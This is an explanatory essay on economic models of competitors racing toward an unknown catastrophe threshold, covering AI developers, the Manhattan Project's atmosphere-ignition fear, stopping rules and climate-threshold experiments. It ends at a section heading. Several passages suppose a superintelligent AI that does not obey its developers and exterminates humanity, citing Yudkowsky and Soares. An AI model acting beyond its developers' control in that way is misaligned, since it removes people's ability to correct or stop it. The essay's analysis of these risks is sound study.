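# Racing toward a catastrophe threshold without crossing it

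## The problem of stopping short of an unseen danger

With some technologies, whoever has the most advanced version benefits, but everyone may be ruined if anyone goes too far. Competitors share an interest in stopping before the catastrophe threshold, the level of capability beyond which a disaster harms them all, but each also has an interest in being ahead of the others. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this conflict formally, mostly for artificial intelligence, though physicists faced a version of it while building the first atomic bomb.

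Whether a catastrophe occurs depends only on the frontier, which is the capability of the most advanced competitor. If three companies are at levels 4, 6 and 9 and the threshold is 8, all three suffer the catastrophe, including the two that stayed below the threshold.

People who run AI companies describe their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens its analysis with that exchange. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a wide group of industry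 leaders asked for US government action and international collaboration on the pace of development. They feared that rival companies and countries would otherwise have an incentive to race into dangerous territory.

### A ladder in the dark

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present the problem as a parable near the end of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute is a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. Transformer's *Book Review* reproduces the passage. The parable begins, "Imagine that every competing AI company is climbing a ladder in the dark". Each rung except the top one multiplies a company's money by five, from 10 billion dollars to 50 billion, 250 billion and 1.25 trillion. If anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the ladder ends.

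Suppose a company cares only about its average winnings and counts death as ending up with nothing. A one-in-five chance of five times the money is worth as much to it as keeping what it has, so it gains by climbing whenever the chance that the next rung is fatal is below 80%. Few people would value their lives that way, but the example illustrates how strongly the parable's fivefold reward encourages risk, even for a climber with no rivals.

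Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the next rung may well bring fame and riches to whoever takes it. They conclude that "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die." That follows only if a fatal rung exists within reach, which reviewers have disputed. Transformer's reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to explain why a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with goals unlike human ones would exterminate humanity. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also considered the central argument unproven.

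The strategic problem, however, arises even if the competitors think a fatal rung is only reasonably likely. For example, the economist Mattias Polborn assumes in his model of the contest that the technology may be safe at every level anyone can reach.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) takes its historical case from 1942, when the United States and Germany were both exploring nuclear weapons. Whichever side built one first could expect a decisive advantage in the war. Physicists in both countries worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea and wipe out life on earth.

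Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, recalled in his memoir that when J. Robert Oppenheimer told him an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. Albert Speer, the German minister of armaments, wrote that Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer on whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was unhappy at the prospect that it might not. Among the American physicists, Hans Bethe was convinced that accidental ignition posed no danger, but others were less sure. Stanislaw Ulam remembered Enrico Fermi joking, on the drive to the first test, that it would take a miracle to ignite the atmosphere and that he put the chance of a miracle at about ten percent.

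Compton did not hold to his first reaction. According to Richard Rhodes's 1986 history, which Polborn quotes, Compton decided not to proceed if calculations put the chance of vaporizing the earth above approximately three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project went on.

Polborn calls this degree of precision "pure fantasy". He argues that within any one physical model of the explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or does not, so the probability is 0 or 1. The physicists could be unsure only about whether they had picked the right model, and they had reason to be. An early hydrogen-bomb test later released 250% of the energy its designers had calculated, because they had assumed that lithium-7, an isotope in the fuel, would be nearly inert, and it was not under the conditions of the explosion.

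A small calculation brings out how much the objection matters. Suppose someone is 99% confident in the model and accepts its figure of three in a million, but thinks that if the model is wrong the chance of ignition is one in a hundred. The total chance is then

0.99 × 0.000003 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. That is more than thirty times Compton's limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error in the model. Polborn suggests that a realistic estimate might have been about 1%, though he offers this as a guess and derives it from nothing. The difference is enormous in human terms. With roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, a chance of three in a million corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths and a chance of 1% to about 23 million, before counting anyone not yet born.

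Much larger explosions have since failed to ignite the atmosphere, so the feared threshold was not there. The case is still evidence about how people decide when they fear one. Compton at first would accept no risk, but he came to accept a small one while a rival was at work. The number he used for that risk depended on a calculation that nobody could fully check without running the test.

### Edges and slopes

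How hard it is to stop in time depends on whether competitors know where the threshold is. If they do, each can advance right up to it and stop, and rivals can specify it in an agreement. Each also has a clear reason not to cross it, because crossing means certain ruin, so greed alone is not enough to push them over.

A catastrophe threshold is just as sharp, and just as fixed by nature, when nobody knows where it is. Competitors cannot tell the last safe step from the fatal one before taking it, and one who stops early can never be sure that stopping was necessary. The ladder and the burning atmosphere are both examples of this problem.

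On a slope, the danger grows with each step, so there is no threshold to find. Polborn notes that the "catastrophe" in his model could also stand for something short of extinction, such as AI replacing a large majority of traditional jobs so fast that everyone suffers. Such damage might well come in stages, which would give people some chance to notice it and turn back. The economist Thomas Schelling described the brink of nuclear war as a slope on which a person may slip without choosing to fall.

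Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp threshold. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." On their view, any disaster that leaves survivors to learn from it will almost certainly come from a much less capable system, and so will probably not be taken as evidence about superintelligence. If they are right, developers can infer little from an absence of serious accidents about how close they are to the threshold.

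### Why an unknown edge looks like a hazard rate

For developers who keep advancing, a hidden threshold acts like a risk attached to each step. Suppose they have five more steps ahead and are sure that one is fatal, but have no idea which. In a hundred equally likely worlds, the threshold lies at step 1 in twenty, at step 2 in another twenty, and so on up to step 5.

| Step | Worlds intact before the step | Worlds lost at the step | Hazard rate | Survival probability after the step |
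|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0% |

The hazard rate is the chance of disaster in the next small step, given that none has happened yet. The survival probability is the chance that no disaster has happened by a given point. In the table, the hazard rate at step 3 is 20 out of the 60 remaining worlds. The survival probability after step 3 is the product of the chances of getting through each of the first three steps, or 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.40.

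In each of these worlds, the edge is fixed from the start and chance plays no part. But the developers cannot tell which world they live in, so when they decide whether to take the next step, their ignorance is equivalent to a lottery. The ladder parable's company with no fear of death would take the first four steps, since each carries a risk below 80%, and it would survive them in only one world out of five.

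The same reasoning holds when capability rises smoothly. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below level *x*, the survival probability at *x* is 1 − *F*(*x*). The hazard rate is *F*′(*x*) / (1 − *F*(*x*)), the probability density of the threshold at *x* divided by the probability of reaching *x* safely. Fudenberg and Koh instead start from a hazard rate and observe that it is "as if" disaster strikes when the technology crosses some unknown threshold. A constant hazard rate λ corresponds to an exponentially distributed threshold, with survival probability *e*^(−λ*x*) at level *x*. In the stepwise version, with a constant hazard of 20% per step, 33% of worlds survive five steps and 11% survive ten.

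What developers can infer from a clean record depends on what they believed beforehand. If the hazard is constant, surviving earlier steps does not change the risk of the next one. Under the beliefs in the table, each safe step raises the estimated risk of the next, because fewer places remain where the edge could be. This can happen even if there may be no edge. Suppose fifty of the hundred worlds have no edge, and the edge lies at each of the five steps in ten worlds apiece. After four safe steps, sixty worlds remain, fifty of which have no edge. Confidence that the technology is harmless has risen from 50% to 83%, but the hazard rate has also risen, from 10% at the first step to 17% at the fifth. A developer could therefore truthfully cite its record as evidence of safety when its next step would be the riskiest so far.

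The equivalence holds only if stopping is safe. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so a firm that stops keeps its profits and adds no further risk. That assumption would not fit a capability that could cause disaster in any year it exists.

A hidden threshold differs from a true lottery in two practical ways, even when the probability of catastrophe is the same. First, research might locate the threshold before anyone reaches it, whereas no amount of study can predict a fair lottery draw. Second, a company that advances to a level another company has already reached adds no new risk, because that level has proved safe. The total risk therefore depends only on how far the most advanced company has gone.

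### When one competitor's mistake ruins everyone

Contestants on the television show *The Price Is Right* also compete to get near a hidden limit without passing it, since the prize goes to whoever bids closest to an item's true price without exceeding it. But a contestant who bids too high ruins only his own chances. If the price is $800 and the bids are $700 and $900, the $700 bidder wins because the other bid too high.

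If the catastrophe threshold is 800 and one developer stops at 700 while another goes to 900, both are lost. Caution protects no one from a rival's recklessness, and its only sure effect is to leave the cautious developer behind if nothing goes wrong. Restraint therefore helps when the others practise it too. Yudkowsky and Soares use this point against the argument that responsible developers should hurry to stay ahead of irresponsible ones. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that good intentions do not make the AI obey, so it does not matter who "wins" the race.

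Each side's choice thus depends on what it expects the other to do. The usual way to analyze such situations is to look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no competitor gains by departing alone. Suppose two climbers are both on the third rung. If neither would gain by climbing while the other stays put, stopping there is an equilibrium. But if each expects the other to climb to the end whatever happens, stopping saves nobody and forfeits the money. Climbing together can therefore also be an equilibrium, even though both would prefer that neither had climbed further. The same ladder may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for anyone in it.

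### How this differs from cutting corners on safety

A more familiar worry about technological races is that competitors skimp on safety to finish first. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues modelled this worry for AI development in 2016. In their model, teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and once one team succeeds, the others stop operating. Comparing that model with his own, Polborn points out that whether disaster follows depends only on the winning team's safety choice. A careful winner keeps everyone safe, so it matters a great deal which team wins.

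The threshold problem has no finishing line. Every competitor has some version of the technology to sell or use, a stronger version earns more, and each must decide how far to go. Fudenberg and Koh separate this decision completely from speed in their basic model by having both firms advance at the same fixed speed and choose only when to stop for good. Neither firm can make itself safer by slowing down, and crossing the threshold slowly would be no better for a firm than crossing it quickly.

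In a race of speed against safety, precautions take time and effort. Polborn assumes that restraint takes neither, and that a developer who limits what its AI may do independently is only at a disadvantage because its product is weaker than that of a rival who allows more. Making precautions quicker and easier would therefore help a great deal in the first situation but not in Polborn's.

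## How far a single developer should go

A developer without rivals must also decide when to stop. It wants more capability and does not know where the catastrophe threshold lies, but it would not fall behind a competitor by stopping. Its stopping point is a baseline for judging a race, because only the risk that racing developers take beyond that point comes from competition.

### The stopping rule

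Let *u*(*x*) be what the technology is worth to the developer if it stops safely at level *x*. Let *L* be the further loss it suffers in a disaster, on top of losing that value. As before, *F*(*x*) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below *x*. A plan to stop at *x* has the expected payoff

(1 − *F*(*x*)) *u*(*x*) − *F*(*x*) *L*.

A slightly more ambitious plan earns a little more if the threshold lies further on. If the threshold lies within the extra stretch, the developer forfeits *u*(*x*) and suffers *L* as well. The two effects balance where

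*u*′(*x*) / (*u*(*x*) + *L*) = *F*′(*x*) / (1 − *F*(*x*)).

The left-hand side is the gain from the next small step divided by the total loss a disaster would cause, and the right-hand side is the hazard rate. The developer should advance while the left side is larger and stop when the two are equal.

If a disaster only reduces the payoff to zero, *L* is 0 and the left side is the percentage growth of the payoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm without rivals follows this version of the rule. They later use that firm's stopping point as a lower limit on how far two competing firms will go.

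Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the developer receives *x* if it stops safely at *x* and loses *L* if it crosses. The expected payoff is (1 − *x*)*x* − *xL*, which is highest at

*x* = (1 − *L*)/2.

With *L* = 0.5, the developer stops at 0.25 and has a 25% chance of crossing the threshold on the way. With no extra loss it would go to 0.5, and with *L* = 0.9 only to 0.05. At *L* = 1 it would not start at all, because the loss from a disaster would equal the most that any technology in the range could earn. A developer that cares only about its average payoff would accept the 25% risk at *L* = 0.5 even without pressure from a rival.

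### Why a safe arrival is no reason to go on

Suppose the developer reaches 0.25 and nothing happens. It now knows that the threshold lies somewhere between 0.25 and 1, and it may feel that its caution was excessive. If it goes on to some higher level *y*, the chance of crossing on the way is (*y* − 0.25)/0.75, and its expected payoff is

[(1 − *y*)*y* − 0.5(*y* − 0.25)] / 0.75.

The expected payoff is highest at *y* = 0.25, where the developer already is. Moving to 0.35, for example, would carry a 13% chance of disaster and reduce the expected payoff to 0.237, whereas staying put guarantees a payoff of 0.25.

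By surviving, the developer has ruled out only the threshold locations it has already passed, which no longer pose a risk. Every remaining location has become more likely by the same factor. The original plan already accounted for this, since the developer could stop at 0.25 only if it had arrived there safely.

Evidence from another source can change how far the developer should go. If a study convinces the developer that no threshold lies below 0.5, the developer can move to 0.5 without risk and should stop there. If it learns instead that there is an even chance that no threshold is within reach, with the rest of its beliefs unchanged, it should continue to 0.625 and accept a further 25% chance of disaster. This reassuring evidence leads the developer to take a risk it would otherwise have refused.

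The stopping point also depends on the payoffs. If the developer finds a way to limit the damage, so that *L* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, its stopping point moves to 0.4. If each unit of capability becomes twice as valuable while *L* stays at 0.5, the stopping point moves to 0.375.

### Lessons from unknown tipping points

Environmental economists have studied the same choice, with a stock of pollution in place of capability. Kemp posed it in 1976 as the problem of eating a cake of unknown size, and Tsur and Zemel applied it to natural catastrophes in the 1990s. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, prove Tsur and Zemel's main result under weaker assumptions: a planner who starts low should advance until the marginal gain equals the hazard rate times the damage, and then stop for good.

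A planner who starts above that point should stay there. Going further is too risky, and going back doesn't reduce the risk, because the present level has already proved safe. The exception is a level so high that the planner would want to come down even if no catastrophe were possible. In the numerical example, a developer that took over a project at 0.4 should keep it there, although it would never have chosen to go beyond 0.25 itself. Two developers with the same beliefs and payoffs can therefore settle permanently at different levels, for example because one advanced recklessly early on and no catastrophe followed.

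*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) applies this kind of learning to climate policy, with a planner who learns about the threshold by watching how the climate responds. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) reports that Lemoine and Traeger found a substantially higher optimal carbon tax once they allowed for such thresholds. The tax puts a price on each further step toward the threshold, so the planner is exercising caution before anything has gone wrong.

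### When a crossing goes unnoticed

We have assumed so far that the developer learns at once whether it has crossed the threshold. In Liski and Salanié's model, the planner cannot observe the crossing, and the catastrophe may come only later. They compare the crossing to the first crack under a skater on thin ice, after which the ice may hold for a while before it breaks. An AI developer would be in this position if its latest system were already past the threshold but had not yet done any damage.

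The "legacy of the past" is the probability that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that nothing has happened yet. Suppose the developer in the example jumps straight to 0.25, and a crossing takes two years on average to show itself, with the same chance of doing so each month. If nothing happens, the legacy falls from 25% on the first day to 17% after one year, 11% after two and under 3% after five. With this delay, waiting teaches the developer about steps it has already taken. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety if the developer advanced recently, because a recent crossing would have had less time to show itself.

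How a planner should respond to the suspicion that a catastrophe is already coming depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié take the example of a pandemic in which too many infections could make the health system collapse. If the planner puts a high value on lives, a strict early lockdown is worthwhile because it reduces the damage from a collapse that may already be under way. As time passes without a collapse, the planner grows more confident and lets infections rise again, to the earlier level or beyond it. If retreating would achieve little, a stronger suspicion gives the planner more reason to enjoy the benefits while they last, so it ends up going further.

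Human extinction seems closer to this fatalistic case, since nobody would be better off for having built a less capable system before it happened. But this conclusion depends on the model's assumption that nothing can prevent the catastrophe once someone has triggered it. A developer that suspected the threshold had been crossed would have an obvious reason to shut its system down if that could still avert the catastrophe.

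Delay also encourages risk because people discount later harm. With a discount rate of 5% a year and an average delay of twenty years, expected damage counts half as much in Liski and Salanié's formula as it would if disaster followed immediately.

Guillouet and Martimort study a milder kind of threshold. Crossing it goes unnoticed and raises the rate at which catastrophes arrive from zero to a fixed positive level, so the planner may survive for a long time after crossing it. Survival is therefore weak evidence that the threshold still lies ahead. This evidence is a reason for more caution, because it means there is more left to protect. The planner becomes less restrained only near the far end of the range where the threshold could be, when they are almost sure they have already passed it.

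The right policy thus depends heavily on beliefs about the danger, which decision-makers may get wrong. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) finds that caps on early actions can improve welfare when those beliefs are biased.

### Growth against extinction

None of these models determines how large the loss *L* should be when the disaster is extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) approaches the question through how much money people accept in return for small risks to their own lives. He imagines a society that can run an AI. Each year the AI runs, it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. When the society switches it off, the danger ends and the gains remain.

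Jones's version of the stopping rule is to run the AI until

value of a year of life / annual consumption = growth rate / hazard rate.

He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption per person at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard rate, the right-hand side is ten. The society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

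How long the society runs the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The ratio then rises so slowly that the society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling. The society then stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

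If the hazard rate is 2% a year instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to five, which is below six, and the society should not run the AI at all. The answer therefore depends heavily on the hazard rate, which nobody knows, and Jones says that his own figures are "completely made up". People with different levels of consumption would also have good reason to disagree. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half times their annual consumption, and would want to run the AI even at the 2% hazard rate.

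In a second model, Jones asks what one-time risk of extinction a society should accept to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for several outcomes, including a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
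|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite consumption is worth little more than fast growth. When γ is 1 or below, wellbeing has no ceiling, and Jones's society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. Longer lives affect how much risk is acceptable far more than riches do, because they directly offset the risk of death and don't lose their value as people grow wealthier.

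Caring more about future generations can make the society accept either less risk or more, depending on whether AI lowers the death rate. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption possible, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not change the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because Jones's measure of welfare adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, and all future generations benefit from longer lives.

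Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths would reject these larger figures. Jones acknowledges that in his model a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people's instincts differ. The model also leaves out the possibility of waiting while safety research reduces the risk.

### When standing still is dangerous too

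Jones's society is perfectly safe once it stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that this is unrealistic if any risky technology already exists. Their argument rests on the distinction between transition risk and state risk, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Transition risk comes only from advancing, such as building the first superintelligence. State risk, such as the risk of asteroid strikes, accumulates for as long as the world remains vulnerable.

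Under pure state risk, faster progress can save lives. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard rate of 1% a year before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 50 years, the probability of survival is 61%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the probability rises to 78%. If the world stops halfway, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

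Speed helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect one because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. In their model, better technology allows more consumption but also makes it more dangerous, and society can give up some of that consumption to reduce the hazard rate. With one choice of numbers that fits their assumptions, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate if people consume all the gains, but halves it if they keep consumption constant and devote the gains to safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so a sensible planner shifts toward safety, and the hazard rate first rises and then falls. In Jones's model, the same change in values leads society to switch off its AI.

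This optimism depends on the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves allow that faster growth could increase risk if policy failed badly enough.

Transition risk gives no general reason for speed. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, while never doing them avoids it. Rushing may also make each experiment more dangerous. Suppose the world needs ten experiments to reach safety, and they carry a risk of 1% a year at one experiment a year but 4% a year at two. The yearly risks add up to 10% at the slower pace and 20% at the faster one. An additional state risk of 1% a year until the experiments are finished would raise these totals to 20% and 25%.

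Going even slower does not help in this example. At one experiment every two years, with a hazard rate of 0.25% a year from the experiments, the total risk is again 25%, because the world spends twenty years exposed to the state risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes more generally that the safest growth rate may be finite but is above zero as long as there is any state risk. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, quotes the passage.

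The argument for speed applies to technology as a whole, and an AI developer advances only one part of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. The world has some chance of surviving forever if the technology grows slowly enough, but if it grows too fast, the safety measures never catch up and catastrophe is certain. A developer that pushes ahead while safety research keeps to its old pace is much closer to this counterexample. Other dangers, such as pandemics or nuclear war, would justify a developer going past its stopping point only if the new capability helped reduce them.

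## Why groups respect a known threshold and overrun an uncertain one

When several developers compete, each weighs what it would gain by advancing against what it would lose in a disaster. It has no selfish reason to consider the others' losses. Selfish competitors may still avoid crossing the catastrophe threshold, provided they know fairly precisely where it is.

### Narrow and wide ranges

Suppose the most advanced developer earns 2 for every unit of capability it passes safely. If it crosses the threshold, it keeps its past earnings but loses 100 and can't go any further. If it knows the threshold is at 100 units, it stops there.

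Now suppose the developer knows only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 90 to 110. The first unit past 90 carries a one-in-twenty chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 5 for a gain of 2, so the developer stops at 90 and takes no risk.

If the threshold lies somewhere between 50 and 150, the first unit past 50 carries an expected loss of only 1, so the developer continues. The chance that the next unit crosses the threshold rises as the developer advances. At 100, with 50 units of the range left, the next unit has a one-in-fifty chance of causing a loss of 100. That is an expected loss of 2, which equals the gain from that unit. The developer therefore plans to stop at 100, but half the time it crosses the threshold before getting there.

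| Where the threshold may lie | Hazard rate at the near edge | Developer's stopping point | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 5% | 90 | 0% |
| 75 to 125 | 2% | 75 | 0% |
| 50 to 150 | 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0 to 200 | 0.5% | 150 | 75% |

The single developer's stopping rule applies here too, with the limit at a hazard rate of 2% per unit. The critical width is 50, the loss divided by the gain per unit. If the range is no wider than that, the developer stops at the near edge. Beyond that width, the developer goes further as the range widens, even though the average location of the threshold is always 100.

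The developer raises its average payoff from 100 to 125 by planning to go to 100 instead of stopping at 50. A rival that stays behind gains nothing and has a 50% chance of losing 100. If the front-runner earns its money by taking customers from rivals, those rivals have a reason to follow. Once they have all advanced, their gains cancel out but they still face the risk. When the range is 90 to 110, the front-runner's self-interest leads it to avoid the risk, which also protects everyone else.

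### From a dilemma to a coordination problem

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) develops the theory for countries deciding how much to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Without a threshold, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving the cuts to others, although all would be better off if every country made them.

A known threshold with a large enough loss beyond it turns the countries' problem into one of coordination, in which each wants to do its part as long as it expects the others to do theirs. Once the others have done their share, the last country's effort decides whether the catastrophe happens, so its slacking would be ruinous. Giving up together is also an equilibrium, because no country can avert the catastrophe alone. But the countries can agree in a treaty to aim for the equilibrium in which they all do their part,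 and they then comply because they fear the catastrophe.

In Barrett's numerical example, twenty countries must cut 600 units between them, or 30 each. Every unit cut brings each country a benefit of 1 by reducing ordinary climate damage, and each further unit costs a country more than the last. A country that abandons its share saves 420.5 after allowing for the lost benefits, so it will do its share if the catastrophe would cost it more than that. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50. If that cost is between 50 and 420.5, the countries face a dilemma even though they know exactly where the threshold is.

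Suppose instead that the threshold lies somewhere between 590 and 610. Certain safety now requires 30.5 units from each country. A country that contributes slightly less saves 29.5 per unit and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points per unit, so it will contribute its full share only if the loss from catastrophe is at least 590. If the range is 550 to 650, that loss must be at least 3,150. The loss that makes complete safety worthwhile for the group rises only from 50 to 55 and then to 78.

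In Barrett's table, the loss needed for self-interested countries to hold firm is much higher, at 8,703 for the narrower range and 9,923 for the wider one. These figures are hard to reconcile with his formula for each country's best choice, which gives the lower ones. With either set of figures, uncertainty about the threshold creates a large gap between what the group wants and what its members will do.

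Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect in the model. A country that cares only about its average loss treats an even chance of losing 400 or 1,600 the same as a certain loss of 1,000, and a small shortfall still triggers the full loss.

Barrett jokingly suggests a doomsday machine that would set off a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases. A threshold that an AI company declares for itself lacks that deterrent, because passing it does not automatically cause a disaster. Barrett's serious advice is to find incentives that do not depend on the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave each country a reason to join once the others had.

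### Paying to stay safe

Laboratory experiments have mostly tested these ideas by asking groups to pay for their own protection. Players cross the threshold by contributing too little.

The best-known version is in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008). Each member of a six-person group received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. The players could not talk to each other. If the fund ended below €120, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever money they had left, depending on the treatment.

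When the risk of loss is 90%, members of a group that pays nothing keep €4 each on average, while members of a group in which everyone pays their share keep €20 each for certain. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats the 90% version of the original game, reports that most groups across the original's three treatments failed. Failure is less surprising at 10%, since players who pay nothing keep €36 on average. Knowing the threshold does not help if the expected loss from crossing it is small. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups missed the target by a small margin, so they paid for protection they did not get.

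Barrett attributed the failures at 90% mainly to the ban on talking. He and Dannenberg tested the theory with communication allowed in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and ran four treatments with ten groups of ten in each. Every student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and each chip bought earned everyone in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and pledged to buy a certain number of chips, but neither the proposal nor the pledge was binding.

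With a known threshold of 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the two failures, a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the damage could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine groups bought too few chips to have any chance of success, and the tenth had a 7% chance. With both kinds of uncertainty, three groups had a chance of between 9% and 20%. All four groups that had a chance fell short of the threshold when it was drawn at random.

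The students facing an uncertain threshold understood that they needed to do more. They proposed 166 chips per group on average, compared with 152 when the threshold was certain, but they bought only 77. Most were averse to risk according to a questionnaire, but the researchers found no link between risk aversion and how they played.

### How narrow the range must be

The follow-up paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), added three narrower ranges to the 150 and 100–200 treatments. If everyone else does their share, a student who drops one expensive chip saves €0.95, net of the €0.05 the chip would have earned. With a threshold between 145 and 155, dropping the chip adds a 10% chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50. With a threshold between 140 and 160, it adds only a 5% chance, an expected cost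 of €0.75, so the student gains by dropping it. The theory therefore predicts a critical width of 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips, above which a student gains by dropping a chip.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups that removed all risk | Average chips bought per group | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
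| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted it would. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that did not remove all risk still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group bought even 140 chips. Students in the wider ranges still bought more than the zero chips the theory predicted, and many bought exactly their ten cheap chips as a compromise between their own interest and the group's.

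Students also trusted each other less when the threshold was uncertain. In the certain treatment, 2% said they had "not at all" trusted the others to keep their pledges, compared with 41% in the treatment with the widest range. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret this as a response to incentives, since players who knew the threshold had good reason to keep their pledges and to expect others to do the same.

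The width of 15.8 chips applies only to this game. Doubling the €15 loss would double the width. Climate Central quotes Barrett's view that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall to near zero before countries' incentives changed, but under his own theory they could change with more uncertainty than that if the loss is large enough.

### Taking from a stock of unknown size

In an older series of experiments, from the 1990s, Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman let members of small groups, usually of five, request shares of a common stock without knowing its exact size. If the requests added up to more than the stock, everyone got nothing. This setup is closer to a technology race, in which restraint means giving up a gain.

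Their 1990 experiment compared a stock of exactly 500 with stocks that could be anywhere from 250 to 750 or from 0 to 1,000. A 1995 experiment used five ranges, from 495–505 to 220–780. Barrett and Dannenberg, who review these studies, report that players asked for more when the range became very wide, but that moderate widening made no significant difference. The usual explanation is that when the size is very uncertain, people overestimate the stock and expect others to ask for more too.

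Players who calculate selfishly would produce the same pattern without any misperception. If five players know that the stock is between 465 and 535, then in one equilibrium they request a total of 465, which they are certain to get. If the range is 250 to 750, in equilibrium each player requests 125, for a total of 625, and the stock is large enough only one time in four. A group deciding as one would request a total of 375 and get it three times in four.

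Uncertainty can also make people more careful. In 2001 the same three researchers asked groups of five to pay toward a shared benefit that required a minimum total. When that minimum was low on average, players paid more as it became less certain.

### Repeated rounds and early warnings

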